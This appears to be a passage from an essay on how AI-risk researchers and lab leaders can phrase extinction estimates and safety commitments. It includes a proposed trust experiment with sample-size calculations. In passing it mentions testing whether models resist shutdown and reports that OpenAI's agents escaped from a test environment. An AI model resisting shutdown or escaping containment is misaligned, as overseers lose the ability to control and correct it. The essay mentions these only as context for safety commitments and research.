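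A researcher's first draft might be a single sentence:

> The probability that AI kills everyone by 2040 is 15%.

A revised version could read:

> I'd guess there's a 15% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. Nobody can measure that, but I can measure whether today's models resist being shut down. I've published my test and said what would count as resistance. I'll publish the results on 1 June, whatever they are, and say whether they change my guess and why. I also think the law should require tests like this one.

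The first draft sounds like a finding. The second separates the guess from the measurement and gives the researcher a deadline. The promise to publish is hardest to keep if the result is dull or embarrassing. A company that supplies its model might also want a veto over the results, so the researcher has to settle that before making the promise.

The sentence about the law could also reduce trust in the researcher. The megastudy plan cites research in which people trusted climate scientists less after a message about the need for new policies or changes in behaviour. Removing the sentence would avoid that loss but hide what the researcher wants, so the sentence should stay. Changing the guess in June might do less damage than the researcher fears. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an experiment in which the public found researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own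 work and said they would do better.

The number could also make some listeners less worried, as the experts' 5% may have done. The researcher should accept that, because the aim is to report a belief, not to frighten people as much as possible.

A lab leader is more likely to rely on the replacement argument:

> I think there's a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. But if we stopped building it, a less careful company would build it anyway.

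The revised version keeps both beliefs:

> I think there's a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. We keep building it because we think a less careful company would build it within months if we stopped, though we can't prove that. We won't release a model until two outside testers confirm that it has passed the safety tests listed on our website, even if a rival releases one first. The testers will publish the date of their decision, so you can compare it with our release date. This rule doesn't cover models that only our own staff use. It runs until the end of 2028, and we'll give 90 days' notice before we change the rule or the tests.

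The first draft would let the company excuse almost anything it did by pointing to what rivals would do. The second draft still cites rivals to explain why the company exists, but not to excuse an untested release. It mentions a rival's launch because that is when the company will most want to break the promise. A journalist could check the promise by comparing two dates.

The company may lose customers while it waits, and understaffed testers could delay a safe model. The sentence about models for staff will probably attract the most criticism. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the July incident, and listeners will ask why the company doesn't promise more. But without the sentence, many would assume the rule covered every model. If the leader finds the sentence too embarrassing to say aloud, the company could extend the rule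 to models for staff.

Promising cures and cheap energy instead seems unlikely to have helped the leader defend the company. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

### A trial that could settle the question

To test whether these changes affect trust, a researcher could show people statements that differ only in whether they include a number and whether they include a commitment. The speaker could be the head of an invented AI company, because lab leaders are probably most at risk of the trust penalty. Each participant would read a statement made of one randomly chosen sentence from each row of this table, giving four possible versions.

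| Part | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040." | "I think there is a real chance that AI kills everyone by 2040." |
| Commitment | "We won't release a model until two outside testers confirm that it has passed our published tests." | "We care a great deal about safety, and we work hard to test every model before we release it." |

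The sentences in the right-hand column keep the statements about equal in length and in how much concern they express. Without them, people might trust the longer statement just because it said more about safety. The researcher should also write several versions of each sentence, so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

#### How many people it needs

Suppose that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is

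n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error.

Testing whether a commitment changes the effect of a number is more interesting, but it takes more people. Suppose the number lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations without a commitment and has no effect with one. The difference between these two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is also 0.2. Estimating it involves four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and the study needs about 785 people per version.

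| Question | Difference to detect | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one version earn more trust than another? | 0.2 | 393 | 786 for two versions |
| Does a commitment change the number's effect? | 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| Does a commitment change the number's effect slightly? | 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

A trial with 3,140 people seems the best compromise. It could also detect an overall effect of the number, or of the commitment, as small as 0.1, because each comparison would be between two groups of 1,570 people. But if a commitment only halved a penalty of 0.2, the interaction would be 0.1 and the trial would probably not detect it.

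These four versions wouldn't fully test calculation, because the speaker never uses the number to justify anything. The researcher could add a third option to the first row: "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, but our models will save more lives than they endanger, so we are going ahead." That would make six versions and require 4,710 people. The larger sample would be worth the money, since research on sacrificial dilemmas predicts that the speaker will lose much more trust with this sentence than with the number alone.

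#### What to measure

To measure trust, the researcher could use Hendriks and colleagues' inventory, which has six items on expertise (competence), four on integrity (honesty) and four on benevolence (goodwill). *No harm in being self-corrective* combined honesty and goodwill into one score, and the items were very closely correlated. A trial should report the two separately, though they may rise and fall together.

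Participants should also say how likely they think extinction is and whether they support a specific law, such as mandatory outside testing. The trial needs both questions because Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Everyone should answer the extinction question in the same format. AI Impacts got substantially lower estimates when people chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal.

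With five outcomes, the researcher has to name the most important one beforehand, because even if nothing in the statement had any effect, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one outcome looking significant at the 5% level, assuming the outcomes were independent. Honesty is the obvious choice for the main outcome, because the argument for commitments depends on whether people believe that the speaker will keep them.

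Two other ideas in the megastudy plan are worth copying. It removes people who fail attention checks before assigning anyone to a text, so that the texts can't influence who drops out at that stage. It also lets participants divide real money between themselves and a scientific society, because people can say they trust someone without being willing to pay for it. An AI trial could replace the society with an organisation that tests models.

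#### Breaking the commitment

A week later, the researcher would invite everyone back to read a short news report about the same company. Half would read that the company waited for the outside testers, and the other half would read that it released its model before they had finished because a rival had launched first. Only some of the people in each half would have heard the company promise to wait, so the researcher could distinguish anger at a broken promise from anger at an early release.

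That comparison is another interaction. It needs 785 people in each of four groups (promise or no promise, waited or released early), so 3,140 people have to come back. If 80% return, the trial has to start with 3,925. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that rate, recruiting 3,925 people would cost about $32,000, plus whatever the researcher pays them to return.

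The researcher should compare how much trust each company has at the end as well as how much it lost. In Huppert and colleagues' experiment, the politician who said "never" lost more support than the candid one but still ended with more. If the company that broke its promise also ends with more trust than a company that never made one, public opinion does little to deter false promises, so inspections and fines have to deter them. If it ends with less, speakers have a selfish reason to promise only what they will do.

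The company has to be fictional because inventing a broken promise by Anthropic or OpenAI would spread a false story about a real company. Participants should learn at the end that the company was made up. However, they will have no prior opinion of the speaker, whereas many Americans already distrust real AI leaders. The results would also apply only to lab leaders. Repeating the first part for an advocate and a researcher would take another 6,280 people, for a total of 10,205.

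### Signs that a statement has failed

Most speakers will never run a trial, but they can watch what happens after they speak. Any of these should prompt a new draft:

- Headlines keep the number and drop everything else. If nobody reports the promise, it was probably too long or came too late in the statement.
- People agree about the danger and distrust the speaker more than before. A campaigner who tracks only concern about AI will mistake this for success.
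- Listeners can't say what the speaker wants. It takes ten minutes to ask three people the next day.
- Listeners remember a bigger promise than the speaker made, for example that the company will stop training models when it promised only to delay releases.
- A supporter and a critic disagree about what would break the commitment.
- The statement spreads widely but only among people who already agreed. Views and reposts, as Lichtenberg warns, can make agreement look much wider than it is.
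- Someone puts two of the speaker's speeches side by side and finds a different main worry in each, chosen to suit the audience. Ng's complaint then applies, even if both worries are sincere.
- Colleagues say that the speaker talks differently in private.

A speaker can fix the first three problems with better wording. If people remember the promise as bigger than it was, the speaker should correct them publicly and soon, even if the misunderstanding is flattering, because people may already be relying on it. If the speaker's colleagues hear a different story, better wording won't help, and the speaker has to change what they tell one of the two audiences.
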